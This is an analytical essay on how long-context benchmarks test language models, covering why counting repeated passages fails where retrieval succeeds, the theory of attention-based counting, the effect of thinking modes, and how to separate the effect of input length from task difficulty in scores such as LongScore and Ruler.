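Easy synthetic tests have practical advantages over questions about real documents. Yang and colleagues point out that questions about real documents are expensive, because people have to write and check them, and that models may have seen the documents in training. It is also hard to tell why a model failed such a question. A program can generate new synthetic items for every test and change one property at a time, as NOLIMA did with the wording of its questions.

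A low score on an easy test can also be more informative than a high one. A model that cannot find one plainly worded sentence in 60,000 tokens is unlikely to be reliable on a report of that length, but finding the sentence does not show that a model is reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found failures of this kind in 2024, when the best models already seemed to have mastered needle tests. They hid a sentence giving a "special magic number" for a city in up to 64,000 tokens of news articles, and ran the test in five languages. The best models found the number about 96% of the time in English and 36% in Somali, although it was the same seven digits in either language and a model hardly needed to know Somali to spot it. When the researchers hid three such sentences and asked about the largest number, accuracy was 40% in English and zero in Somali.

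GLM-5.2's results on one-hop questions are a more recent example. The model answered 16 out of 16 correctly at 10,000 characters but only 8 out of 16 at a million, which would be a good reason not to rely on it for inputs of that size. Failures need checking too, since a model may have found the answer but given it in a form that the scorer rejects.

Test designers can also make these tests harder without giving up their advantages. Yang and colleagues hid one fictional biography among many others, so that the needle no longer stood out. They found that models retrieve numbers more easily than other kinds of information, and that an out-of-place needle makes the harder tasks easier. The needle in a passkey test is both a number and out of place. The effect of numbers was large enough that some models did better at working out the age difference between two people than at just retrieving several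 people's attributes, most of which are not numbers.

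## Why does counting fail where retrieval succeeds?

In LongBench's counting task, the model has to both decide whether each passage is identical to an earlier one and keep a tally of the new ones. In the toy example, the passages come in the order kiwi, Danube, kiwi, Kepler, Danube. The correct judgments are new, new, repeat, new, repeat, so the tally ends at 3.

To retrieve a passage, the model only has to compare each passage with the summary, so 30 passages require 30 comparisons. In counting, any passage may match any other, and 30 passages form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. Retrieval can also succeed when the model represents the other 29 passages only vaguely, as long as the right one matches the summary best, whereas a single wrong judgment in counting usually makes the answer wrong.

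Either job could explain the near-zero scores of 2023. Researchers have studied tallying much more closely, and part of its difficulty comes from how attention works.

### What averaging does to a count

The weighted average that attention produces suits retrieval well. If one passage takes nearly all the weight, the average is close to a copy of that passage's stored content, $v$. If the passage appears $c$ times and each copy takes $1/c$ of the weight, the result is

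$$\frac{1}{c}v+\frac{1}{c}v+\dots+\frac{1}{c}v=v$$

The model gets the same content whether the context contains two copies of a passage or twenty. That content is enough for retrieval, but it doesn't show how many copies there were.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about whole inputs. Pasting a text in twice doubles every word's count but doesn't change its share of the text or the averages. The argument assumes that the model has no information about token positions. Real models have some, and a model with access to a word's share and the total length can multiply them to get the count.

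LongBench numbers its paragraphs, so the last number gives the total. Suppose a model has marked every new passage with 1 and every repeat with 0, and then averages the marks. In the toy example it gets 3/5 = 0.6, the last paragraph is number 5, and 0.6 × 5 = 3. Precision is harder to achieve. With 50 passages, 30 new ones give an average of 0.60 and 31 give 0.62. A model that answers immediately has to tell these averages apart and multiply correctly before it writes its first token.

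Yehudai and colleagues also analyse a method that concentrates attention on the items to count. The task is to state how often the last token of a sequence has occurred. The last token attends only to its own $c$ occurrences, including itself, so its own weight is about $1/c$. A later part of the model then converts $1/c$ into $c$. The values for neighbouring counts quickly become hard to distinguish:

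| Counts to tell apart | Values of 1/c | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.500 and 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.100 and 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 20 and 21 | 0.050 and 0.048 | 0.002 |

Yehudai and colleagues prove that the layer doing this conversion must get wider in proportion to the longest input it handles. A model has a fixed size, so the method cannot work at every length.

### What the theorems rule out

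Nearly all language models are transformers, which are built from layers of attention. Several theorems describe limits on how transformers count, but each depends on assumptions that matter for passage counting.

A model can avoid the averaging problem by giving every word in the vocabulary its own coordinate in the list of numbers that represents a token. An average over the input then gives each word's proportion separately, and Yehudai and colleagues prove that a single layer can count perfectly this way. This works only if the list is at least as long as the vocabulary. Qwen3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers but has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so words must share coordinates and their counts interfere with each other.

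A more general theorem covers models with any number of layers. It assumes limits on how strongly each part of the model can amplify a small difference in its input. For some sequence in which one token appears $n$ times before the final token, the error in the count is at least

$$\frac{n}{2}-\frac{(HK_1K_2)^L\,R}{m^{1/d}-1}$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $L$ is the number of layers, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the limits on amplification, $R$ is the largest size of a token's representation, $m$ is the vocabulary size, and $d$ is the length of the representation. If the second term is small, the model must sometimes be wrong by about half the sequence's length.

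For a real model, the second term is enormous. Qwen3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 36 layers. If $K_1$, $K_2$ and $R$ are all set to 1 for illustration, the term includes $32^{36}$, which is about $10^{54}$, divided by $m^{1/d}-1$, which is 0.003. The bound is then far below zero for any input that could exist, so it doesn't prove that Qwen3-8B must miscount anything. The theorem describes what happens as length and vocabulary grow while a model's weights stay within limits, but it doesn't establish whether a current model can count 50 passages.

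Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that a transformer cannot count if it has no position information and every token can attend to every other. Real models do encode positions, and each token attends only to earlier ones. Another of their theorems, which is closer to real models, concerns a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If the influence of position fades to nothing with distance, the model's final internal states for the two become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. Computers store these states with limited precision, so beyond some length the two states are identical and the model must give both sequences the same answer.

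Barbero and colleagues measured this difference in Gemma 7B, an open Google model. With a string of ones, the difference approached the limit of numerical precision at a length of around 50. With varied digits, it shrank more slowly. Wikipedia passages are far more varied than a string of ones, and an extra passage adds hundreds of tokens, so this collapse probably explains little of LongBench's low scores.

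*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can represent a wide class of conditions on how often tokens occur, including any combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts. Suitable weights therefore exist, although training may not find them.

Experiments suggest that transformers often don't learn to count reliably. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count in sequences of 50 tokens, and errors rose sharply as soon as the test sequences were longer than that. They also asked four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to give counts immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as sequences grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had seen much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic in training, made far smaller errors. The same architecture can therefore count much better or worse depending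 on its training. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to count or add up ones, by far its most common answer was 100. The model seems to have been estimating, with a bias toward round numbers.

### Counting records that don't repeat

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* reports the most detailed recent experiments, which test counting on its own. The researchers scattered between 1 and 20 records through essays by Paul Graham and asked the model how many there were. In one record, Seoul received a score of 86 in the 2024 city score audit. Every record in an input names a different city, so the model doesn't have to recognize repeats.

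One experiment compared answers with and without thinking in 12 groups of open models, using 14 counts and eight lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each combination had 30 inputs, for a total of 80,640 answers. Ten groups each contain one model whose thinking mode users can switch on or off. The other two pair a standard model with a separately trained reasoning version, so some of the difference between their answers may come from training.

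When models answered without thinking, they had difficulty even with the shortest inputs. At 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across the groups was 100% with 3 records, 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. A text of 1,000 tokens is about two pages long, so distance cannot be the main problem, and the number of records matters even when they are all close together.

Thinking raised average accuracy by between 28 and 63 percentage points, depending on the group. These are the averages over all counts and lengths for six of the 12:

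| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| Nemotron Nano v2-9B | 17.9 | 60.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B (two versions) | 50.1 | 78.1 |

The smallest Qwen model with thinking did far better than the largest Gemma model without it, so a counting score is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the model used thinking.

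Thinking did not remove the effect of length. With thinking, the small model Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly in all 30 inputs of 1,000 tokens, compared with 36.7% of them without thinking. At 20,000 tokens, thinking raised its accuracy only from 33.3% to 43.3%. Across inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, thinking raised the average accuracy of two larger models, from 29.1% to 72.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 39.7% to 87.6% for Gemma-4-31B. Their largest losses came when there were many records to count in a long input.

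Some of these losses have other causes. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 without thinking and 14 times with it. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached its 4,096-token limit before answering, and nine of those 12 replies had started repeating phrases. The main Qwen run also left out a standard adjustment for inputs beyond 32,768 tokens. In a separate run with that adjustment, the model's average was higher with thinking at every length.

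### Broad and targeted retrieval

To see why thinking helps, the researchers examined attention in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on inputs of about 10,000 tokens. Without thinking, the models use what the researchers call broad retrieval, in which certain heads spread their attention over many records at the position where the model is about to write the total. In the heads that did this most, coverage averaged about 80%, where 100% would mean equal attention to every record.

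The information collected this way is imprecise. As a model reads each record, its internal state partly reflects how many records it has passed, but the states for neighbouring numbers overlap. A simple classifier correctly identified the number (from 1 to 10) from these states 46% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 40% for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers suggest a simple model of the resulting errors, in which the estimate varies randomly around the true count by an amount proportional to that count. If the typical error is 10%, an estimate for 3 records is typically off by 0.3 and rounds to the right number 90% of the time. With 10 records it is off by 1 and rounds correctly 38% of the time, and with 20 it is off by 2 and rounds correctly 20% of the time. The real decline is steeper, so this is only a rough description, but it explains why a language model can be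 perfect on 3 records and unreliable on 10 without missing any of them.

With thinking, the models use targeted retrieval. They write out the records one by one, and just before each item, certain attention heads focus on the next record in the input. In one example from Qwen3-8B, around 90% of one head's attention to records went to the next record. Each step is then close to an ordinary needle search, which these models do well.

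*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that the written list matters because it removes a limit on counting one item at a time. To count this way, a model has to update a running total after each item. Within a single pass, information goes through each layer once, so the number of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B, limits the number of successive updates. When the model writes, each new token starts another pass, and the text so far records the progress.

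The researchers also switched heads off to test whether the models depend on them, which attention patterns alone can't show. When the models answered without thinking, disabling the selected broad-retrieval heads changed the count by 54.5% of the true number in Qwen3-8B and 24.7% in Gemma-4-E4B. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. With thinking enabled, disabling the targeted-retrieval heads made the models fail to list the next record 60 and 80 percentage points more often, compared with 10 and 6.7 points for random heads. The final count was always wrong when the targeted-retrieval heads were disabled. But disabling random heads also increased final-count errors, by 36.7 and 56.7 points, so the evidence that particular heads matter is clearest for listing the next record.

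A further test, state patching, copies internal states from one point in a computation to another. Suppose a model has just listed its third record, and the researchers replace its state there with the state from after the fourth. If the state records the model's progress, the model should skip the fourth record and continue with the fifth. Qwen3-8B did so in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 21 of 30. In a control that patched in the state that was already there, Qwen skipped ahead in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. The lists had no numbers, so the models were not reading their place from a written numeral. But the copied state contains the identity of the last record as well as any count, so the models may have retrieved the record that came after it.

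The models take their final number from the list they write. When the researchers erased the models' stored information about the original records but kept the list, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for Gemma-4-E4B. When they erased the stored information about the list, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%.

Two small transformers were trained from scratch to count letters, with the same design and amount of training. The one that had to give the total directly reached 21% accuracy, while the one that learned to list the letters first reached 95%. Each was trained only once, but the large gap suggests that learning to list the items first can greatly improve counting, even without the special training that reasoning models receive.

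### How small errors add up

Listing the items turns one difficult estimate into many easy lookups, and all of them have to succeed. If each of $N$ lookups fails independently with probability $g$, the chance of a correct total is

$$(1-g)^N$$

With 30 lookups and a 1% chance of failure each, this is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. A retrieval test with the same failure rate would give 99%, and most people would call the task solved. The gap between the two scores can therefore be large even if the model's ability to find any single item is identical:

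| Failure rate per lookup | 1 lookup | 10 lookups | 30 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.4% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 59.9% | 21.5% |

The formula also explains how thinking can help so much and still become less effective as inputs get longer. If a longer input raises the failure rate for each passage from 1% to 5%, the retrieval score drops by 4 points, but the score for counting 30 passages drops by more than 50.

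*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* adds a fixed chance of failure to the formula. This version fits the median thinking results well, with a typical error of 3.6 points on held-out counts. But the paper infers $g$ from final answers rather than from individual lookups, so $g$ also includes failures such as running out of tokens. The formula also extrapolates poorly. When fitted to inputs of up to 20,000 tokens, it missed Qwen3-32B's accuracy on longer ones by 44 points.

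The formula is only a rough guide for LongBench's counting task. Overlooking a passage doesn't change the count if the model has registered another copy of it, and counting a repeat as new can cancel out an error that lowered the count. But each step may be less reliable than looking up a city, because the model has to compare a passage with everything before it.

*Counting-Stars* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2024) avoids the problem of accumulated errors because, despite its name, it doesn't ask for a total. It scatters 32 sentences through a long text, each saying that a little penguin had counted a certain number of stars. The model must list those numbers, and the prompt includes the words "summation is not required". The score is the share of the 32 numbers that the model recovers, so missing one lowers the score by about 3 percentage points.

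Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.3% on the English version of Counting-Stars. If it had an 83.3% chance of finding each sentence, independently of the others, it would find all 32 only $0.833^{32}$ of the time, or about 0.3%. A model could therefore score above 80% on Counting-Stars and near zero on a test that gives credit only for a complete count. Gemini 1.5 Pro's English score fell to 37.1% on a harder version, in which each sentence gives a wrong number and then corrects it. That version still tests recall, along with the ability to choose between two numbers.

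### Counts that a model holds but doesn't output

A wrong total might also come from the last step, in which the model turns its internal state into a number. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested this with short prompts that asked, for example, how many cats a passage mentioned. When Qwen3-8B could answer only with a digit from 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely above the 11.1% expected from random guessing. A probe, which is a simple formula fitted to predict the count from the model's internal state, was right 98.7% of the time after rounding.

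Garcia explains the failure by how a model chooses its next token. The model compares its final internal state with a stored list of numbers for each token and gives high scores to tokens whose lists align with the state. As the count changes, the state moves in a direction almost at right angles to the lists for the digits, so the change does little to make "7" more likely than "6".

Retraining only the stored lists for the nine digits raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write anything. Adjusting part of the attention layers instead gave 83.1% accuracy when the model could write anything. So the mismatch at the output accounts for some of the failure, but the count also has to reach the output in a usable form.

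One of Garcia's results limits this explanation. On prompts in more natural language, Qwen3-8B was already right 88.7% of the time, despite the same nearly 90-degree angle. Poor alignment in the layers Garcia probed does not by itself prevent a correct answer, because later layers can convert the count. They seem to do this for familiar kinds of text but not for artificial ones.

The clean counts that Garcia found and the overlapping ones in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* differ less than those descriptions suggest. Both report how much of the variation in the count a probe explains. Garcia's figure is above 99%. For counts from 1 to 9, 99% leaves a typical error of about 0.26, so the probe's estimate rounds to the correct count around 95% of the time. With inputs of 10,000 tokens, the other paper's probe on Qwen3-8B explained 91%, which is too low for exact counting because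 the typical error is about 0.7 and the estimate rounds to the correct count only half of the time.

A model may also not use the count that a probe can read from its internal states. In the longer inputs, the researchers pushed the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B along the probe's direction, and the models' totals did not reliably go up or down. Garcia's results are therefore good evidence that, on short inputs, a model can answer wrongly despite having a nearly correct internal count. Nobody has shown that such a count exists for a LongBench item with 50 passages and 20,000 tokens.

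### Recognizing repeats

Much less evidence isolates the other half of the task. The closest test is XAbsence, from *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which gives the model two sets of numbered passages from old books. The second set contains exact copies of the passages in the first, in a different order and with some missing, and the model has to name the missing ones. The prompt states how many are missing, so the model has to match copies but doesn't have to keep a long tally. Running XAbsence and a record-counting test on the same models would show whether matching or tallying causes more of the errors.

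Yehudai and colleagues also prove a theorem about repeats, where the task is to tell whether any item in the first half of a list reappears in the second. A single layer of attention has to pass a summary of the first half to the second, and the summary's capacity must grow in proportion to the number of items. The proof covers only one-layer models, and 50 passages is a small number in any case, since a summary of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits.

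Attention should match exact copies easily. When a model reaches a repeated passage, its tokens can attend to the earlier copy, much as in key-value retrieval, which Claude-1.3 already handled almost perfectly in 2023. A model that must answer immediately therefore seems more likely to fail at tallying the passages than at matching them, though this is an inference, not a measured result.

A model that can write out its work may be able to both match identical paragraphs and count the distinct ones. *Fast-Slow-Thinking* (2025), which proposes simplifying a task before solving it, includes a worked example of LongBench's counting prompt with 40 paragraphs. In the first step, the model is asked which paragraphs are the same and sorts them into eight sets. Every number from 1 to 40 appears exactly once, so the grouping is at least consistent, and the model then only has to count the sets.

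There seem to be no published scores for current thinking models on the LongBench counting task. Results on other counting tasks suggest that thinking should help, though how much is somewhat uncertain. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models could reliably count occurrences of one word in a paragraph but did considerably worse when they had to count several words at once. In *UNICBench*, thinking reduced GLM-4.6's average error on text counting from 75.3 to 46.9, but most of that reduction came from a few items with extremely high counts. On most of the other items, the model performed about equally well with and without thinking.

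Thinking can also fail when a model uses up its tokens copying the input. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, found that reasoning models copy more of the input into their reasoning as inputs get longer. In one test, a model had to find the three most frequent words in a long string of invented ones. It copied the input until it reached its 16,384-token limit and never gave an answer. An average LongBench counting input is about 14,000 tokens long, so a model with the same limit that began by copying it out would have few tokens left for counting.

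## Is a falling score caused by length or by the task?

Suppose models A and B both score 40 on a test with inputs of 128,000 tokens. On short versions of the same questions, A scores 90 and B scores 45. Model A can do the task but loses more than half of its accuracy when the input is long. Model B loses little because it already fails most of the short versions.

Base ability is a model's score on the same task when the input is short. If $B$ is base ability and $r$ is the share of it that survives in a long input, the long-input score is

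$$S = B \times r$$

Model A scores 90 on short inputs and keeps 44% of that score on long ones, while model B scores 45 and keeps 89%. Both score about 40 on long inputs, so the long-input score alone can't separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the task. This matters most for passage counting, since models that answer immediately often miscount even in short inputs.

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of the task by testing the same task at several lengths, by adding padding to a fixed problem, and by making the problem harder while keeping the length the same.

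### Comparing long inputs with short ones

Bai and colleagues built LongBench-E, with its three length bands, so that users could see how scores change with length within one task. These are the English retrieval scores of the two best models:

| Model | Under 4,000 words | 4,000 to 8,000 | Above 8,000 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 99.0 | 90.7 | 66.7 | −33% |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 85.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | −5% |

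The gap between these models on the main set could be due to chance, but they differ more clearly when scores are split by input length. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored higher than ChatGLM2-6B-32k on short inputs and lower on long ones. Its 99.0 on short inputs shows that it could do the task. Its score on long inputs may have fallen partly because the longest ones were truncated. ChatGLM2-6B-32k's drop of 4 points is within the range expected by chance with 100 items per length band.

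Each band contains different items, though, and for some tasks the items differ in more than length. In the benchmark's question-classification task, a longer input contains more worked examples, and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's score rose from 57.7 in the shortest band to 75.3 in the longest. On one set of questions about single documents, its score rose from 43.0 in the second-longest band to 61.8 in the longest, but the longest band has only 13 items.

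*Ruler* controls length more tightly by generating 500 items for each of 13 tasks at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks include several needle tests, finding the most frequent words in a list, and tracing chains of assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1. It reports an "effective length" for each model, which is the longest input at which the model's average score exceeds 85.6. That threshold is the score of Llama2-7B, an older open model, at 4,000 tokens.

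| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | 32K | 95.5 | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| LWM-7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3 | 68.1 | 65.0 |

A fixed threshold mixes base ability with the effect of length. LWM-7B misses the threshold even at 4,000 tokens, so its effective length is below that. Yet it loses only 17 points by 128,000 tokens, while Llama-3.1-70B loses 30, and the two end up with nearly the same score. A fixed threshold also exaggerates small differences. Llama-3.1-8B misses it by 0.9 points at 64,000 tokens, and a slightly lower threshold would double the model's effective length. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scores 10 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B, which the effective lengths don't show.

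A model's scores across all tested lengths are more informative than any single length derived from them. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that covers many long-input abilities, argues for testing every model at the same set of lengths and reporting how each ability declines as the input grows.

*100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt LongBench's two passage tasks and six other tasks so that their length can be set. For retrieval, a program picks an article, adds others as distractors until the input is close to the target length, and shuffles them. For counting, it repeats some of the articles. Each task has 100 items at each of five lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

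Base ability in this benchmark is the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The metric, LongScore, is the relative change from that average. At length $l$ it is

$$LC_l = \frac{S_l - B}{B}$$

which is the same as $r - 1$ in the notation above. A LongScore of −20% means that the model has lost a fifth of its short-input score. These are the results for four open models, averaged over all eight tasks:

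| Model | Base ability | Average, 8K to 128K | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

Ranking the models by their long-input average gives the same order as ranking them by base ability. Ranking them by LongScore instead moves Llama-3.1-8B from third place to first and Qwen2.5-14B from first to last.

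Part of this reversal comes from how the models were set up. The Qwen models had windows of 32,000 tokens, which the researchers stretched to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that adjusts how a model encodes positions. The Llama models support 128,000 tokens without it. Two of the five test lengths were therefore beyond the Qwen models' original windows, and the average doesn't show how much their scores fell within those windows.

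Qwen2.5-14B still gave more correct answers on average than Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama's better LongScore doesn't make it the better choice for long inputs in general. Researchers can use LongScore for other questions, such as whether a method for extending context windows has preserved what a model could already do.

### Ratios near the guessing baseline

Dividing by base ability works badly when base ability is close to zero. LongBench's counting task shows this clearly if we apply the same ratio to the LongBench-E bands:

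| Model | Under 4,000 words | Above 8,000 words | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k | 9.8 | 1.1 | −89% |
| ChatGLM2-6B-32k | 3.0 | 5.0 | +67% |
| LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k | 0.0 | 0.0 | undefined |

ChatGLM2-6B-32k got five counting items right on long inputs and three on shorter ones, a two-thirds increase that could easily be due to chance. LongChat-v1.5-7B-32k has no ratio because the formula would divide by zero.

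Guessing distorts the ratio even without noise. Suppose a guess earns 5 points and a model scores 10 on short inputs and 5 on long ones. Its LongScore is −50%, although it has lost everything it could do beyond guessing. Subtracting the guessing baseline $g$ from both scores fixes this case:

$$\frac{(S_l-g)-(B-g)}{B-g}=\frac{5-10}{10-5}=-100\%$$

But the correction makes the denominator smaller, so chance variation affects the result even more. If base ability is no higher than the guessing baseline, there is no measured ability for length to reduce, so no formula can measure length's effect. Yang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that LongScore fluctuates when base ability is weak.

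The guessing baseline can also change with length. LongBench's retrieval task always has 30 passages, but 100-LongBench reaches longer lengths by adding articles. Suppose a retrieval input of 2,000 tokens has two articles and one of 128,000 tokens has 40. A model that guessed at random would score 50% on the short input and 2.5% on the long one, giving it a LongScore of −95%, which would look like a severe problem with length. The actual numbers of articles will vary, but some of the measured decline in retrieval probably comes from having more candidates.

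In counting tasks, the amount of work also grows with the input. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) classifies tasks by how quickly their work grows with input length. The work stays constant in an ordinary needle test, which has one needle at any length. It grows in proportion to length when a task requires labelling every entry, and with the square of length when a task depends on pairs of entries. In LongBench's counting task, going from 17 passages to 50 makes the input about three times as long but raises the number of pairs ninefold, from 136 to 1,225. A lower score on the longer input could therefore come from the extra comparisons, the longer tally or the length itself.

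### Adding padding to a fixed problem

A test can isolate the effect of length by keeping the problem the same and surrounding it with irrelevant text. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) took this approach in *Same Task, More Tokens* because earlier studies had changed the length and the task together.

"Same Task, More Tokens" uses true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. In one, Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must say whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. Each fact opens a short paragraph, and the rest of the input is padding. As padding lengthened the inputs from about 250 tokens to 3,000, average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%.

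Accuracy fell from 92% to 68%, a relative loss of 26%. But half the answers were true and half were false, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy therefore fell from 42 points above chance to 18, a loss of 57%. Some of the loss came from models giving no answer, which counted as wrong.

In their most informative test, Levy and colleagues padded the input with copies of the two key paragraphs instead of irrelevant text, so the facts appeared throughout. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant padding. Difficulty in finding the facts therefore could not have been the only cause of the decline.

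These models are now old, and 3,000 tokens is a short input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 30,000 tokens and measured retrieval directly. They used problems from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, plus a task of adding three variables. They placed the information needed for each problem at the start, the question at the end, and essays by Paul Graham in between.

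In a separate run, the model had to recite the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. A retrieval test on the same problems would have shown almost no decline.

Du and colleagues then made the padding less distracting. They replaced the essays with blank space, and later masked the padding completely, so that the model could attend only to the tokens it would have had in the short version. Masking left these scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

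| Task | No padding | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.1 | 66.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 |

Competition for attention can't explain these losses, because masking removes the padding's terms from the denominator of the attention formula. Only the distance between the evidence and the question has changed.

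The distance between the information and the question doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy either. In another experiment, the researchers kept that distance the same by putting the blank space at the front and the information right before the question. The model could attend to the blank tokens, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.

Du and colleagues' conclusion that length alone hurts performance is slightly too strong, because each experiment left one other possible cause in place. Masking the padding and putting it before everything else would remove both causes. Both models use RoPE, under which attention depends on the distance between tokens and not on their absolute positions, so the model would then compute essentially the same thing as for the short input, and the drop in performance should disappear. A more exact conclusion is that long distances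 and extra tokens can each hurt performance, even when the extra tokens mean nothing.

A model with perfect retrieval can recite a passage when asked, but may still fail to use it while solving a problem. In a further test, Mistral-7B first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem in a new, short prompt. When the input was padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this method raised its score on arithmetic problems from 35.5 to 66.7. The score also rose by 5.6 points without padding, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input.

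Scores fell much less for larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still scored 100 at adding variables, while its arithmetic score fell from 87.8 to 80.8 and its general-knowledge score from 82.4 to 81.4. Gemini 2.0 improved at arithmetic. The figures for Claude are hard to use because two tasks have identical rows, which looks like a copying error. The researchers did not test recitation on the commercial models, so the finding that scores fall even when retrieval succeeds comes from only two small open models.

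Padding can also make newer models reason less, an effect that these experiments did not measure. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found this effect in models that reason before answering when the prompt contained irrelevant text. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten the average reasoning by 18%, and longer prompts cut it by 50%. On 30 mathematics problems, most of the loss in accuracy was on those of medium or high difficulty. An easy problem may need so little reasoning that a model can still solve it with half as much. A padding test built on easy problems can therefore miss a loss of accuracy that the same padding would cause on harder ones.

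### Making the task harder at a fixed length

The opposite approach keeps the input at one length and changes what the model must find. Jain and Velingker did this with PredicateLongBench, whose main task is to find words in alphabetical order. A toy list might read:

*plum, fig, lime, pear, quince, apple*

The sorted run is "fig, lime, pear, quince". The real test uses a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings, roughly 128,000 tokens, in which exactly one run of five strings is in alphabetical order.

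The researchers then added eight near-misses, which are runs of five with two words swapped, like "fig, pear, lime, quince" in the toy list. They either scattered these through the list or clustered them near the correct run. In another variant, the list had no added near-misses but the prompt asked for the longest sorted run instead of a run of five. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort and a limit of 16,000 output tokens:

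| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the sorted run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight scattered near-misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With eight clustered near-misses | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest sorted run | 23 | 12 | 2 |

Length barely changes between the versions, so it can't explain why Opus 4.6 scores 97 on one and 1 on another. It would be meaningless to say that this model can or cannot use 128,000 tokens without naming the task.

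The "longest run" variant is the cleanest comparison because the list and the correct answer are the same. A model told to find five words can stop when it finds them, but a model looking for the longest run has to keep track of the longest one so far and check that no later run is longer. With that change in the question, Opus 4.6's score fell by 74 points.

The scattered near-misses are harder to interpret. Five words can appear in 120 orders, and 10 of those are alphabetical order with two words swapped. A random list of 26,000 words should therefore contain roughly 2,200 near-misses by chance (26,000 × 10/120), so adding eight more should hardly matter.

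A possible explanation is that repetition makes the planted words easy to spot. As written, the published procedure copies them from elsewhere in the list and leaves the originals in place. The correct run would then consist of words that appear twice in a list where almost every other word appears once. Planted near-misses would also consist of repeated words, so repetition would no longer identify the correct run. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the results on real documents are consistent with it. Words repeat anyway in real documents, and scattered near-misses did much less harm there: Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6% to 11%.

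Clustering the near-misses probably helps by revealing roughly where the correct run is. On real documents, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 93%, well above its score with no near-misses. The 98% in the table therefore shows that the model can pick out the correct run once its approximate location is revealed, not that near-misses are harmless when they are close together.

Another variant kept the number of tokens constant but used shorter words, so the list grew from about 26,000 words to 60,000. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, this time with up to 128,000 output tokens. Two inputs can therefore have the same length in tokens even though one has more than twice as many places to search.

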